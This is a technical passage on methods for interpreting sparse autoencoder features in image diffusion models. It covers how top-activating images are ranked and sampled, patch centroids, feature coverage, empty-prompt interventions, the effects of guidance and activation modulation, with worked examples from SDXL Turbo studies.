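The mean suits features that spread over large areas, such as styles, lighting, textures and backgrounds. For a snow-texture feature, a snowfield should rank above a picture with one bright snowball. The maximum is better for features that respond to small things. Among the most active features in the sloth image, Surkov and colleagues found one for buttons on a suit and one for necks and neck accessories. Ranking images for the button feature by the mean would put a close-up of one large button, or a sheet of fifty small ones, ahead of a portrait with a single clear button. The maximum avoids this bias towards larger areas, but one odd cell can put an image first, as in image C.

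Most features in down.2.1, the "composition" block, seem to cover little of an image. In a baseline count on random prompts for another test, Surkov and colleagues found that a feature was active somewhere in 6% of images on average, but covered more than a tenth of the area in only 0.3%. If the count used the $k = 10$ dictionary, about 307 of the 5,120 features are active in a typical image. Together they have at most 2,560 nonzero activations, or roughly eight cells each on average. If a feature usually covers eight cells, the images with its highest mean activation will often be those where it covers an unusually large area.

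Other researchers, including Xu and colleagues, rank images by a feature's largest activation. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* ranks 10,000 generated images by the largest activation at any position and shows the top six. Top images from different papers may therefore differ because of the ranking rule, even if the features are alike.

### The top-5% sample

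Instead of showing the highest-ranked images, Surkov and colleagues usually draw from a pool near the top. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate an image for every caption and compute the feature's spatial mean activation.
2. Discard all images where it is zero.
3. Sort the remaining images from highest to lowest.
4. Keep the top 5%.
5. Draw the images to show at random from those.

Surkov and colleagues generated 50,000 images for captioning their features. For a feature that is active on 4% of that many images, step 2 leaves 2,000 images and step 4 leaves 100. If a feature is active on only 20 images, the pool contains one image, so a random draw always shows the image that activates the feature most. Below 20, the calculated pool size is less than one, so the procedure needs an extra rule. A feature that is active on half of all images has a pool of 1,250.

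The percentage is taken of the images that activate a feature, so the same percentage can select very different shares of the whole collection. The pool is 0.2% of the collection for the feature active on 4% of images and 2.5% for the feature active on half of them. Large differences like this are likely within one dictionary. In the baseline count for down.2.1, features were active on an average of 6% of images, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so some features must be active far more often than average.

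The number of active features per position, $k$, also changes the pool. A dictionary with $k = 160$ allows sixteen times as many nonzero activations per image as one with $k = 10$. More images then pass step 2, most of them with weak activations, and the top 5% includes images further down the ranking, so top-5% samples from the two dictionaries are not directly comparable.

Surkov and colleagues show only two or three images per feature in most of their figures, though they draw ten when they compute how similar a feature's images are. A small draw can easily miss part of the pool. Suppose that 80 of 100 pool images show tigers and 20 show other striped things, such as rugs and shirts. Three random images all show tigers with a probability of

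$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{79}{99} \times \frac{78}{98} \approx 0.51$$

About half of readers would see only tigers and might mistake a stripe feature for a tiger feature. With ten images, that share falls to about 10%.

The three published captions for feature 4955 of up.0.1, the "style" block, mention an African wild dog, a woman in a leopard-print top and an ottoman with an animal print. No single animal or object appears in all three, so a reader looks for a pattern of patches or spots. For feature 3718 of the same block, all three captions mention giraffes: two standing in the grass, some near a vehicle and one next to an ironing board. The varied surroundings rule out a feature that responds to savannah, but three examples aren't enough to tell whether it responds to the giraffe or to the pattern on its coat.

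### The highest few, or the whole range

Showing the top three or ten images is simpler than drawing from a pool, and anyone with the same collection gets the same result. It also shows the clearest cases, if a strong activation means a clear case. But it shows only extremes, and the images can be near-duplicates. Web data repeats popular subjects, and similar captions produce similar images, whose similar activations place them next to each other in the ranking.

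Random drawing reduces this problem but does not remove it. Surkov and colleagues drew two images for feature 2 of down.2.1, and both had the same caption, about the Taj Mahal. The three images for feature 1 of mid.0 all came from captions about ceiling fans, and those for feature 5116 from captions about car dashboards. The language model GPT-4o, given a larger set of images for the Taj Mahal feature, described the feature as "Architectural Landmarks and Monumental Buildings". Removing repeated captions and near-identical images before the draw would let two or three images show more of a feature's range. The researcher should still report how many were removed, since many duplicates may mean that the feature responds only to a narrow range of images.

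The few highest-activating images and a top-5% sample both leave out the other 95% of activating images. In an example from image recognition, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained an SAE on CLIP's internal activity for photographs of 200 bird species. The images that activated feature 511 most were mainly gulls, grey above and white below. When they counted activations by species, the feature was active on 29 of 30 western gulls but also on 23 of 30 mallards, which are ducks. It was active on about half of the horned puffins and almost no warblers or hummingbirds. The label "gull", which fits the top images well, is therefore a bad description of the full set. Because the collection contains only birds, the counts can't show whether a grey-and-white boat would activate the feature.

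Sampling across the whole range of activations addresses this, and researchers who study language models often do it. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI sorts a feature's activations into ten equal groups and samples from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches, using up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

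There is some evidence that the wider range helps. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model described each feature from example texts, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted the feature's activity. Descriptions based on the whole range scored significantly better than those based on top examples alone. Showing 20 examples instead of 10 raised the scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than their number. The test used texts read by a model, and descriptions that cover weak activations score higher on it, so it doesn't show that people would understand an image feature better from the wider range.

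Images that activate a feature only weakly can also confuse readers. The feature may be active because a faint version of its concept is present, or because few other features were strong enough to fill the $k$ places. If the activations aren't shown, a reader may give weak and strong examples equal weight and conclude that the feature has no clear meaning. The activation should appear under each image, preferably with a heatmap.

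Images can be spread over the range by activation value or by rank. For automatic captioning, Surkov and colleagues selected nine images by value, at about 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the feature's highest spatial mean. This shows how an image changes as the feature becomes stronger. EleutherAI's groups are based on rank, and sampling by rank shows what a typical activating image looks like. Suppose that the highest mean is 5 and that 1,800 of 2,000 activating images have means below 0.5. The lowest value Surkov and colleagues would sample is then about 0.5, so their method leaves out nearly all of those 1,800 images, while sampling by rank would take nine out of ten images from among them.

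Images with little or no activation are useful too. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image-recognition features, includes a condition that adds the images with the lowest activation to the top ones. For a feature that is inactive on 94% of a collection, thousands of images tie for lowest, and most are unrelated to the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions with harder contrasting examples, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For a tiger feature, such an image might show a plain orange cat, and a reader would learn more from it than from a picture of a kitchen.

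### One patch per image

Xu and colleagues show patches instead of whole images, because much of a whole image has nothing to do with the feature. For each feature and image, their method, D-Scope, finds the position with the highest activation and cuts out a square of four by four grid cells around it. The images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Patches are 128 pixels wide for the generator SANA-Sprint, which has a 32 by 32 grid, and 64 pixels wide for Nitro-1-PixArt, which has a 64 by 64 grid.

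Xu and colleagues keep the 64 patches with the highest activations, taking at most one from each image so that a single picture with fifty buttons can't fill the display. A feature qualifies only if it is active on at least 64 different images. Different images can still be near-duplicates, so the display could show 64 views of the Taj Mahal.

They then summarise the patches in one vector. SigLIP 2, a network that like CLIP places images and texts in a common space, turns each patch $j$ into a vector $\mathbf{e}_{\rho j}$ of length one. With $m_{\rho j}$ for the feature's activation at the centre of the patch, the summary, which they call a visual centroid, is

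$$\mathbf{v}_\rho = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{64} m_{\rho j}\,\mathbf{e}_{\rho j}}{\left\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{64} m_{\rho j}\,\mathbf{e}_{\rho j} \right\rVert}$$

A patch with an activation of 20 counts twice as much as one with an activation of 10. The division gives the result a length of one.

Centroids let people search a dictionary by text without first describing its features. The software embeds a query such as "red dress" and returns the feature whose centroid is closest. That feature may stand for dresses of any colour, so Xu and colleagues also tried subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", which leaves mainly the colour. They use the search to choose features for editing images.

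Because the centroid is an average, it can hide differences among a feature's patches. If half of the patches show cat faces and the other half show car fronts, the centroid lies somewhere between the two groups. Someone looking at the patches would see both groups immediately, so the patches should stay available beside the search results.

Cropping also removes context that may have activated the feature. Feature 2881 of down.2.1, which seems to stand for costumed characters in festive scenes, would probably look like a clothing feature if we saw only the cropped patches. A small outline on the full image would mark the same place and keep the scene visible.

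### Features without enough images

The 64-image minimum can be used to measure how much of a dictionary top images can describe. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 features from each of their 150 dictionaries and calculated the share that were active on at least 64 of 1,000 generated images, which they call the visual-evidence coverage.

Good reconstruction did not guarantee good coverage. In the dictionary with an explained variance of 0.9997, only one of the 184 sampled features (0.5%) had enough images. Given the sample size, the true share could be as high as about 3%, but even then top images would leave nearly all of the dictionary's features undescribed.

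That dictionary came from layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt and was not centred. Centring left the coverage of TopK dictionaries at this layer unchanged at 0.5%. But across all layers and both generators, TopK dictionaries centred on the mean had the highest median coverage of any type, at 75.3%. Their coverage reached 99.5% for both generators at layer 26, the deepest layer Xu and colleagues studied, although they reconstructed their input less accurately there than at layer 2.

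A feature can miss the minimum because it is dead or because its subject is rare. At 1,000 images, the minimum requires a feature to be active on 6.4% of them. The average feature in the baseline count of Surkov and colleagues, active on 6%, would narrowly miss it. For the dictionaries at layer 14, Xu and colleagues also applied the minimum to 10,000 images, where 0.64% is enough. This second count covered all 18,432 features instead of a sample. Some of the results were:

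| Dictionary at layer 14 | Enough images among 1,000 | Enough images among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, TopK, no centring | 45.7% | 77.1% |
| SANA-Sprint, TopK, mean-centred | 75.0% | 99.3% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, TopK, no centring | 39.7% | 67.3% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, TopK, mean-centred | 52.2% | 98.7% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, JumpReLU, no centring | 2.2% | 3.5% |

In the centred TopK dictionary for Nitro-1-PixArt, almost half of the features lacked enough images at first, but nearly all had enough once the collection was ten times larger, so most of those features were rarely active rather than dead. The larger collection hardly helped the JumpReLU dictionary, which gives each feature its own activation threshold instead of allowing a fixed number of features per position. Only 3.6% of its features had been active in the last stretch of training before the saved version, and no collection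 of ordinary captions is likely to produce images that activate the rest.

Scores that cover only the features with enough images can hide how few features qualify. Xu and colleagues used the image-recognition network DINOv3 to measure how much a feature's patches resemble each other. Median similarity was slightly higher for mean-centred JumpReLU dictionaries (0.234) than for mean-centred TopK dictionaries (0.225), but median coverage was only 6.0% for JumpReLU, compared with 75.3% for TopK.

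The choice of features to print can mislead in the same way. The necklace feature in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* was the only one of eight late-step candidates whose six top images shared an object. The paper says so, but a reader who saw only the figure would expect most late features to be as clear. *From Activation to Intervention* excluded features that were active almost everywhere, almost never or mainly on backgrounds before sampling 1,000 for its test. That is reasonable for comparing kinds of explanation, but the results describe only the remaining features, not the whole dictionary. Surkov and colleagues printed the first six and last six features of each dictionary alongside hand-picked ones. These twelve are in effect a random sample, because training starts from random numbers and a feature's place in the list has no meaning.

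### What to report beside the images

A grid of top images needs a caption that gives the caption collection and its size, the number of activating images, the ranking rule, the part of the ranking that the images come from, and the seeds for both the starting noise and the random draw. The number of activating images is easy to leave out, but without it a reader can't tell whether a top-5% sample came from a pool of 1,250 images or of one. A made-up example fits in three lines:

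> The six images shown for feature 1200 (down.2.1, $k = 10$) were drawn at random (seed 7) from the 100 with the highest spatial mean activation, after removal of 12 near-duplicates. Their spatial means are 1.9, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the highest in the collection is 3.2. The collection has 50,000 images, each generated in one denoising step from a LAION-COCO caption, with one noise sample per caption (seeds 0–49,999). The feature is active on 2,000 of them.

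## Generating an image from one feature and an empty prompt

Heatmaps and top-activating images come from ordinary generations, in which a caption sets the subject and hundreds of features are active together. To see one feature by itself, researchers leave the prompt empty and insert the feature in place of everything one block would have added. Surkov and colleagues call this an empty-prompt intervention. A lighthouse feature can produce a lighthouse this way even if no caption in the display collection mentions one.

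Surkov and colleagues' method closely resembles one that Gytis Daujotas used in 2024, though their conference slides present it as new to interpretability research and unexplored in language models. For *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas trained an SAE on CLIP vectors of 1.4 million photographs and generated "feature expression icons", images made with one feature raised to a high value. Daujotas found that the icons helped clarify features that were otherwise confusing. A CLIP vector describes a whole image, so Daujotas did not have to decide where in the image to put a feature. Surkov and colleagues work inside the generator, on a 16 by 16 grid of positions, and put the feature at all of them.

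### The formula, term by term

For a feature $\rho$ in one block of SDXL Turbo, the procedure is:

1. The text encoder processes an empty prompt, and generation starts from random noise as usual.
2. At the chosen block, the software keeps the vectors that enter and discards the block's own update.
3. It adds the same multiple of the feature vector at every position.
4. The rest of the network runs normally, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.

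Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$D^{\text{out}\prime}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\, k\, \mu_\rho\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Here $D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$ is the vector that enters the block at row $i$ and column $j$, and $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is the unit-length feature vector. The three numbers in front of $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ set its strength.

The mean $\mu_\rho$ is the average suggested earlier for heatmap captions. Surkov and colleagues computed it from 50,000 generated images, so the method still needs a collection of captions, but only for this number. The mean excludes zeros, so it measures how strong the feature is when present, not how common it is. A feature that is inactive on all 50,000 images has no mean, so the formula gives no strength for it.

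The factor $k$ is the number of features the SAE allows per position, which is 10 in the published pictures. An ordinary update contains up to ten features and the intervention removes all but one, so Surkov and colleagues multiply by $k$ to compensate.

The researcher chooses the last number, $\gamma$, which sets the strength. Surkov and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ for their standard images. Their app does the same, multiplying the mean by $k$ with no further factor. It always starts from the same noise seed.

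The small dictionary from the made-up SAE example shows what changes. There, $k$ was 2, the common part $b_{\text{pre}}$ was $(1, 1, 0)$, and the rebuilt update was $(4, 5, 2)$, made from feature 1 ("fur"), feature 3 ("backlighting") and the common part. Suppose that the mean activation of feature 1 is 5. Its vector is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, so the intervention inserts

$$2 \times 5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6, 8, 0)$$

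The backlighting is gone and the fur is twice as strong as before. The common part is gone too, because the formula omits $b_{\text{pre}}$. A real SAE decoder with every other feature set to zero would return $(7, 9, 0)$.

Leaving out the common part may matter more in the real model than in three dimensions, because later layers have rarely or never received an update without it. Some of the strangeness in an empty-prompt image could come from this omission rather than from the feature. Surkov and colleagues also leave $b_{\text{pre}}$ out of their shorthand for an ordinary update, where it clearly belongs, so the empty-prompt formula may be shorthand too. Anyone who repeats the method should check whether the code that replaces the update adds the common part, and try both versions.

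### How large the inserted vector is

Take a feature with a mean activation of 3. With $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, the inserted vector has length 30. To judge whether that is a lot, compare it with ten different features that each have an activation of 3. If their vectors are perpendicular, their lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\sqrt{10 \times 3^2} \approx 9.5$$

The intervention inserts a vector about three times as long. In general, the rule overshoots by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ when the features are equally strong and perpendicular. It would be exactly right only if all ten pointed in the same direction. Feature vectors usually lie somewhere between these extremes. If every pair has a dot product of $c$, the combined length is $3\sqrt{10 + 90c}$:

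| Dot product of each pair | Length of the ten features together | Overshoot of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 3.2 times |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 2.3 times |
| 0.25 | 17.1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 30 | none |

These lengths follow from the formula and an invented mean of 3. Surkov and colleagues do not report the lengths of real updates, and the common part, $b_{\text{pre}}$, could change the comparison a good deal. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ had length 20 and were perpendicular to the features, an ordinary update would have length of about 22, and a vector of length 30 would not be far outside the usual range.

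The rule also gives different features vectors of very different lengths. A feature with a mean of 1 gets a vector of length 10 and a feature with a mean of 9 gets one of length 90, although both go into the same block and replace the same kind of update. This difference alone may make one icon look faint and another garish. The rule does not carry over to other dictionaries either. With $k = 160$, as in the later dictionaries, the overshoot for equal and perpendicular features would be almost thirteenfold.

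There is a simple fix. A researcher can measure the average length $L$ of the block's real updates and choose

$$\gamma = \frac{L}{k\,\mu_\rho}$$

so that every inserted vector has length $L$. If $L$ were 12, the feature with a mean of 3 would need $\gamma = 0.4$.

The formula also puts the feature at all 256 positions. By the rough estimate from the baseline count, a typical feature of down.2.1 is active in about eight cells of an image in which it appears. Eight cells at 3 each add up to 24, while the intervention puts 30 in each of 256 cells, for a total of 7,680, or 320 times as much. Filling the grid may be reasonable for a feature that represents a style or a kind of light, but a feature that responds to a shirt button is never active everywhere in an ordinary image. Surkov and colleagues themselves had doubts about switching features on at every position, which they also did for simplicity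 with some unrelated prompts.

### What the intervention leaves running

The feature is isolated in only one block, so these images also reflect the rest of the model's computation. The starting noise is still present, as are the vectors $D^{\text{in}}$ that earlier layers computed from it. The other ten transformer blocks still make their updates, and the cross-attention layers still mix in the vectors that the text encoder produces for an empty prompt. Surkov and colleagues also note that features are still active during generation even though the prompt is empty.

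With the fixed seed and no feature inserted, the empty prompt produces a nature scene that resembles a painting, mostly in green and brown. A feature for foliage, moss or landscape painting would therefore seem to work on this seed even if it had no effect. A feature for something blue and metallic would have to override this default scene before a viewer could see its effect.

The inserted vector is identical at every position, so it contains no information about where anything should go. If the image for a building feature shows a dome in the middle with sky above it, the feature may have supplied the concept of a dome, but the noise and the layers that still run determined the arrangement. The layout of an empty-prompt image is therefore not part of the feature's meaning.

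Later layers also add content, and what they add depends on the prompt. Goodfire observed that when a prompt names a person, SDXL Turbo uses generic face features in down.2.1 and adds that person's details in later cross-attention layers. An empty prompt contains no name, so the image for a face feature should show a face whose age, sex and hair colour are probably whatever the model produces by default.

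### Baselines, seeds and strengths

A viewer needs to compare the finished image with others to separate the feature's effect from that of everything else active during generation.

A feature's image can be compared with two images made from the same seed without the feature. One is the ordinary empty-prompt image, the green and brown painting. The other uses the formula with $\gamma = 0$, which discards the block's update and puts nothing in its place. The two can differ a lot, at least for down.2.1, since an image's composition depends on that block's update. If the image at $\gamma = 0$ already shows flat grey shapes, then flat grey shapes in a feature's image come from the missing update. Only what appears at $\gamma = 1$ and not at $\gamma = 0$ is an effect of the inserted vector. These baselines depend on the seed and the block but not on the feature, so one pair per seed serves all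 5,120 features of a dictionary and adds almost no compute.

Several seeds are necessary because any single noise sample favours some images over others. For example, a feature that represents thin parallel strands may produce grass on a seed that tends towards landscapes and hair on a seed that tends towards faces. Either image alone suggests a specific but wrong label, while the two together suggest a more accurate one.

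Strength is worth varying for the same reason. Surkov and colleagues show images at $\gamma = 0.5$, 1 and 2 for the first and last few features of the down.2.1 and up.0.1 dictionaries. If the mean is 3, these settings insert vectors of length 15, 30 and 60, all longer than the 9.5 that ten perpendicular features would give. A setting of $1/\sqrt{k}$, about 0.3, is also worth including because it would match that length. A subject that is recognisable at 0.3 and only becomes more dominant at 2 is good evidence about the feature, whereas one that appears only at 2 may be what the later layers produce when their input is far outside its normal range.

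Three seeds and three strengths give nine images per feature, or 46,080 for one dictionary. This is slightly fewer than the 50,000 images Surkov and colleagues generated to find activating images. In the one-step setting, each image takes a single pass through the network.

### Objects from one block, textures from another

The four blocks gave very different results.

In down.2.1, the "composition" block, turning on a single feature often produced objects related to it. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine features most active on the sloth prompt and found that the empty-prompt images mostly agreed with the heatmaps and the top-activating images. For some features, the additional images suggested a broader interpretation than the heatmap did. The heatmap for feature 3119 marked the chains of lights at the party, but the other images suggested party decorations in general, and feature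 2345 also seemed to respond to other celebration backgrounds. Surkov and colleagues do not distinguish what the empty-prompt images added from what the top-activating images had already shown.

In up.0.1, the "style" block, the images looked like textures. This fits the features Surkov and colleagues found there, such as tiger stripes, fur, animal hair and a twilight blur. But the images may not show how these features normally work. When the researchers strengthened the same kind of feature only where it was already active, the effect stayed local and most of the picture did not change.

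Filling the grid with one vector can explain the texture look only partly at most, since down.2.1 gets the same treatment and yields objects. But the two blocks sit at different depths. After down.2.1, the network still has the bottleneck and the whole enlarging path to turn a uniform input into a scene, while after up.0.1 less of the network remains. The contrast between objects and textures is therefore real, but some of it may reflect how much of the network comes after each block rather than what the block's features represent. Surkov and colleagues also scored how texture-like the images were and how well they matched the features' captions, but a texture score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

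Features of up.0.0, the "detail" block, gave abstract images that Surkov and colleagues could hardly relate to anything else they knew about those features. They dropped these images from their main figure and showed one more top-activating image instead. They also left out the empty-prompt images for mid.0. The app recommends the method only for down.2.1 and up.0.1, so it is of little use for the other two of the four dictionaries, which contain 10,240 of the 20,480 features.

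A feature that produces an abstract image can still be meaningful. The top images for most of the up.0.0 features were easy to interpret. They showed buttons on a suit, collars, the lower jaw of an animal and the upper part of a tent, all of which are parts of something larger. Surkov and colleagues think that such features often need the right features in earlier and later blocks to have a visible effect. On this account, a collar feature adjusts a neckline that down.2.1 has already laid out, and an empty prompt provides no neckline to adjust.

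For some mid.0 features, applying the formula at every position is close to contradictory. Feature 5102 traces the left border of the main object. Placing it at all 256 positions marks even the middle of the object and the empty background as left borders. The slides describe another feature from this part of the network as "highest in a group", which can't be true of everything in the group.

The project page for *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* supports this second explanation. It describes the active regions of features as scattered in down.2.1 and up.0.1 but localised in mid.0 and up.0.0. The method therefore fails in mid.0 and up.0.0, the two blocks where filling the grid departs most from normal. Missing context could also contribute. To separate the two causes, a researcher could insert the collar feature into the empty-prompt generation at three or four neighbouring positions and leave the block's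 ordinary update everywhere else. If a collar appears, the uniform placement was at fault, but if nothing recognisable appears, the feature probably needs context that an empty prompt doesn't supply.

### Goodfire's 10,240 icons

*Unboxing SDXL Turbo* suggests using empty-prompt images as previews, so that people choosing a feature to paint with can see roughly what it will do. In 2025, Goodfire generated preview icons for all 10,240 features in its own down.2.1 dictionary and arranged them on an interactive map, on which features for hats, buildings, vehicles or facial features form clusters. Each icon comes from a single denoising step with an empty prompt. Goodfire also had a language model label each feature from three such images made with different seeds.

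According to the project page, Goodfire used the technique of Surkov and colleagues. Goodfire itself says it "steered" the generation towards the feature vector, which could mean replacing the block's update or adding to it, and doesn't give the strength it used. If Goodfire added the feature, the block's ordinary response to the empty prompt still contributes to the image, so more of the default image will show through in the icon.

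Icons are most convincing for features with a distinctive subject, because the choice of seed or strength is very unlikely to produce such a subject by accident. Goodfire found features for Munch's "The Scream", the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and the film character Buzz Lightyear, and was surprised to find them in such an early block of the network.

These images are less reliable for features that represent part of a thing. Goodfire found no single feature for a whole cat head. Its dictionary splits the concept into cat eyes, fur around a cat's face, close-ups of cat faces and several more. Goodfire got a cat's head when it painted with a blend of these features, but an odd creature when it used only the strongest one. A viewer who saw that creature as the feature's icon might conclude that the feature represents monsters, or nothing at all.

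In Goodfire's painting app, the user places groups of features in chosen regions, and Goodfire reports that generation works well with no prompt. This suggests that the difficulty comes from combining an empty prompt with only one feature, possibly spread over the whole grid, rather than from the empty prompt alone. The combination gives the later layers very little information.

Some of Goodfire's features represent actions or relations, such as opening one's mouth, hugging and squaring up to fight. Painted in isolation, the mouth feature produces a recognisable disembodied open mouth, but these features show more when other subjects are present. For example, painting the fighting feature between two animals makes them face each other and bare their teeth. An icon for this feature has to include a pair of fighters that the feature doesn't specify, and readers can easily think the feature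 represents those particular fighters.

The formula shows why Goodfire warns about icons for position features, which are the worst case. If the icon for feature 770, the corner feature, is generated with the feature applied at all 256 positions, 252 of those positions are not corners. The model will still produce a picture with a subject, and a person or a labelling model can mistake that subject for what the feature represents. A few heatmaps would correct the mistake, since they would show the same four corners on every image.

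### Inserting a feature under guidance

All of this applies to SDXL Turbo without guidance. SDXL uses guidance by default, so its result depends on which of the two runs receives the feature. Surkov and colleagues showed this with a tiger texture.

Some algebra shows how large the difference is. Suppose that adding the feature changes a run's noise estimate by $\delta$, and that subtracting it changes the estimate by $-\delta$. This is only roughly true of a neural network, and it is more accurate for small changes. With $w$ as the guidance factor, adding the feature to both runs gives

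$$(\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \delta) + w\big[(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + \delta) - (\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \delta)\big] = \hat{\epsilon} + \delta$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the guided estimate without the feature. Inside the square brackets, the two $\delta$ cancel, so the feature keeps its original size. The same calculation for the other arrangements gives:

| How the feature enters the two runs | Effect on the guided estimate | With $w = 8$ |
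|---|---|---|
| Added to both | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted run only | $w\delta$ | $8\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted run, subtracted from the other | $(2w-1)\delta$ | $15\delta$ |

The app's default for SDXL is $w = 8$. At that setting, doubling the strength in both runs gives $2\delta$, a quarter of the $8\delta$ from adding the feature at normal strength to the prompted run only. This is why the tiger texture could stay invisible at twice the strength.

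The table also gives some reason to doubt the finding that adding and subtracting the feature works best. At the same nominal strength, doing both has nearly twice the effect of adding the feature to one run, so it may have looked better only because it was stronger. A fair comparison would reduce the nominal strength by almost half when doing both.

An empty-prompt intervention has a further complication, because it removes the block's ordinary update as well as inserting a feature. If both runs use the same empty text, they start out identical. Let $u$ be the effect of the ordinary update on the noise estimate, $f$ the effect of the inserted vector, and $r$ everything else, again treating the effects as if they simply added up. When the researcher makes the replacement in one run only, the guided estimate is

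$$(r + u) + w\big[(r + f) - (r + u)\big] = r + wf - (w-1)u$$

With $w = 8$, the estimate is $r + 8f - 7u$. Guidance magnifies the feature eightfold, but it also pushes the image almost as strongly away from what the block normally contributes, so the image would not show the feature alone. If the researcher also discards the update in the second run and inserts nothing there, the estimate becomes $r + 8f$. Switching guidance off ($w = 1$) gives $r + f$, as in SDXL Turbo.

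SDXL also takes many steps, 25 by default in the app, and the app's icon function replaces the update at every step. From the second step on, the vectors entering the block already reflect the feature from earlier steps, so its influence can build up over the run. A strength that works in the one-step setting may be far too high here, and researchers making icons with SDXL should look for a suitable range again, starting well below $\gamma = 1$.

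## Comparing the pictures with what happens when the feature is changed

An empty-prompt image shows a feature without most of what normally surrounds it. Researchers can instead keep an ordinary prompt and its starting noise, strengthen or weaken one feature, and compare the result with the original image. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) call this activation modulation in *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, an earlier version of *One-Step is Enough*. If the heatmap covers a tent and the top-activating images show tents, weakening the feature should make the tent fade or vanish.

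### Changing a feature where it is already active

The method adds a multiple of the feature's vector to the block's update:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S^\rho_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

As before, $S^\rho_{ij}$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is its vector. The researcher chooses $\beta$. The change is largest where the heatmap is reddest, and the update is unchanged where the feature is inactive.

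An update that contained the feature at strength $S$ contains it at strength $(1+\beta)S$ afterwards, so $\beta = -1$ removes the feature and $\beta = 1$ doubles it. In the made-up SAE example, the update was $(4.4, 4.7, 2)$ and the fur feature had an activation of 5 along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Modulating it gives:

| β | Vector added | New update | Strength of "fur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | (−18, −24, 0) | (−13.6, −19.3, 2) | −25 |
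| −1 | (−3, −4, 0) | (1.4, 0.7, 2) | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (7.4, 8.7, 2) | 10 |
| 6 | (18, 24, 0) | (22.4, 28.7, 2) | 35 |

Surkov and colleagues use −6 and 6 in their main figure and describe −6 as turning a feature off, but it goes far past that point. An encoder never produces a negative activation, so a fur strength of −25 is outside what the dictionary can describe. If an object vanishes at −6, the cause may be the missing feature or the large opposite vector that replaced it. An extra image at $\beta = -1$ would help distinguish these two causes.

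Even so, modulation can show whether a feature affects the image, which a heatmap and a set of top images can't. Both come from the activations $S$, so they can agree perfectly for a feature that has no effect. Modulation also uses the vector $\mathbf{f}_\rho$, which the rest of the network receives and may or may not respond to. Since the prompt and noise stay the same, any difference between the two images comes from the added vector. Modulation can also distinguish features that share a heatmap. Weakening a food feature should change what is in the bowl, while weakening a roundness feature should change the bowl's shape.

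The method misses positions where TopK has removed the feature, so a faint remnant of the object may survive there.

### Thirty-six features of one sloth image

For the image of the sloth professor at a barbecue party, Surkov and colleagues took the nine features with the highest average activation in each of the four blocks and modulated each one separately.

In down.2.1, the "composition" block, the effects of changing a feature mostly matched the other pictures. Feature 1674 was active on the chains of lights behind the sloth, and the lights disappeared at −6. Weakening feature 4608 removed the umbrellas and tents, and weakening feature 567 removed the people in the background. Weakening feature 4539 removed the sloth's face, which had looked like 3D animation. Weakening feature 4751 changed the type of suit the sloth wore, and weakening feature 1226 changed its shirt, but neither removed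 the clothing. At 6, the same elements became more prominent and sometimes changed.

Three features overlapped on the lights, and weakening 3119 or 2345 removed only some of the chains. The top images of 3119 show party decorations in general. This result neither supports nor undermines that wider reading, because weakening the feature can only remove decorations that are in the image. Testing the wider reading would require weakening 3119 in an image with balloons or paper streamers. Feature 2881 needs a similar test, since it was active on the suit but its top images show costumed characters at festivities. Surkov and colleagues describe the effect of weakening each of the nine features except this one.

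In up.0.1, the "style" block, weakening and strengthening a feature often had opposite effects. Weakening feature 500 added light and strengthening it added shadow, while feature 2727 did the reverse. Feature 3936 turned things blue at −6 and orange at 6. Surkov and colleagues found this remarkable. The formula suggests a simple explanation. At −6 the update contains five times the opposite of the feature, so if the feature's vector points from blue towards orange, its opposite will produce blue. Plain removal at −1 might give a neutral colour instead. On this explanation, the blue image shows what lies in the opposite direction from the feature, which may never have activated on anything blue.

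The results for up.0.0, the "detail" block, were more mixed. Six features had the effects their pictures suggested, including 775 (buttons on a suit), 153 (the lower jaw of an animal) and 1550 (collars). Features 2221, 2648 and 1604 did not. Surkov and colleagues give no reading for 2221, but the other two have clear pictures. Feature 1604 is active on the right part of the image, which can't be removed, so it is hard to say what effect to expect. Feature 2648 is more puzzling, because its top images show pavilions, the party scene has tents, and feature 5005 in the same block, which is for the upper part of tents, worked as expected. Perhaps 2648 responds to tents that other features produce.

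These failures are easy to overlook because the main figure of the 2024 version shows only the five most active features per block, and all five from up.0.0 worked. The three failures appear only in the longer list of nine.

In mid.0, the bottleneck block, the pictures were readable for eight of the nine features, such as 1388 (people in the background) and 1935 (chests), but 3018 was difficult to interpret. Yet most interventions in this block had very subtle effects. Someone who saw only the heatmaps and top images would consider mid.0 about as well understood as up.0.0. The interventions may have been too weak. $\beta$ multiplies the activation, so if a block's activations are small compared with its updates, the same $\beta$ makes a smaller relative change. Surkov and colleagues don't report those sizes, so this explanation remains possible.

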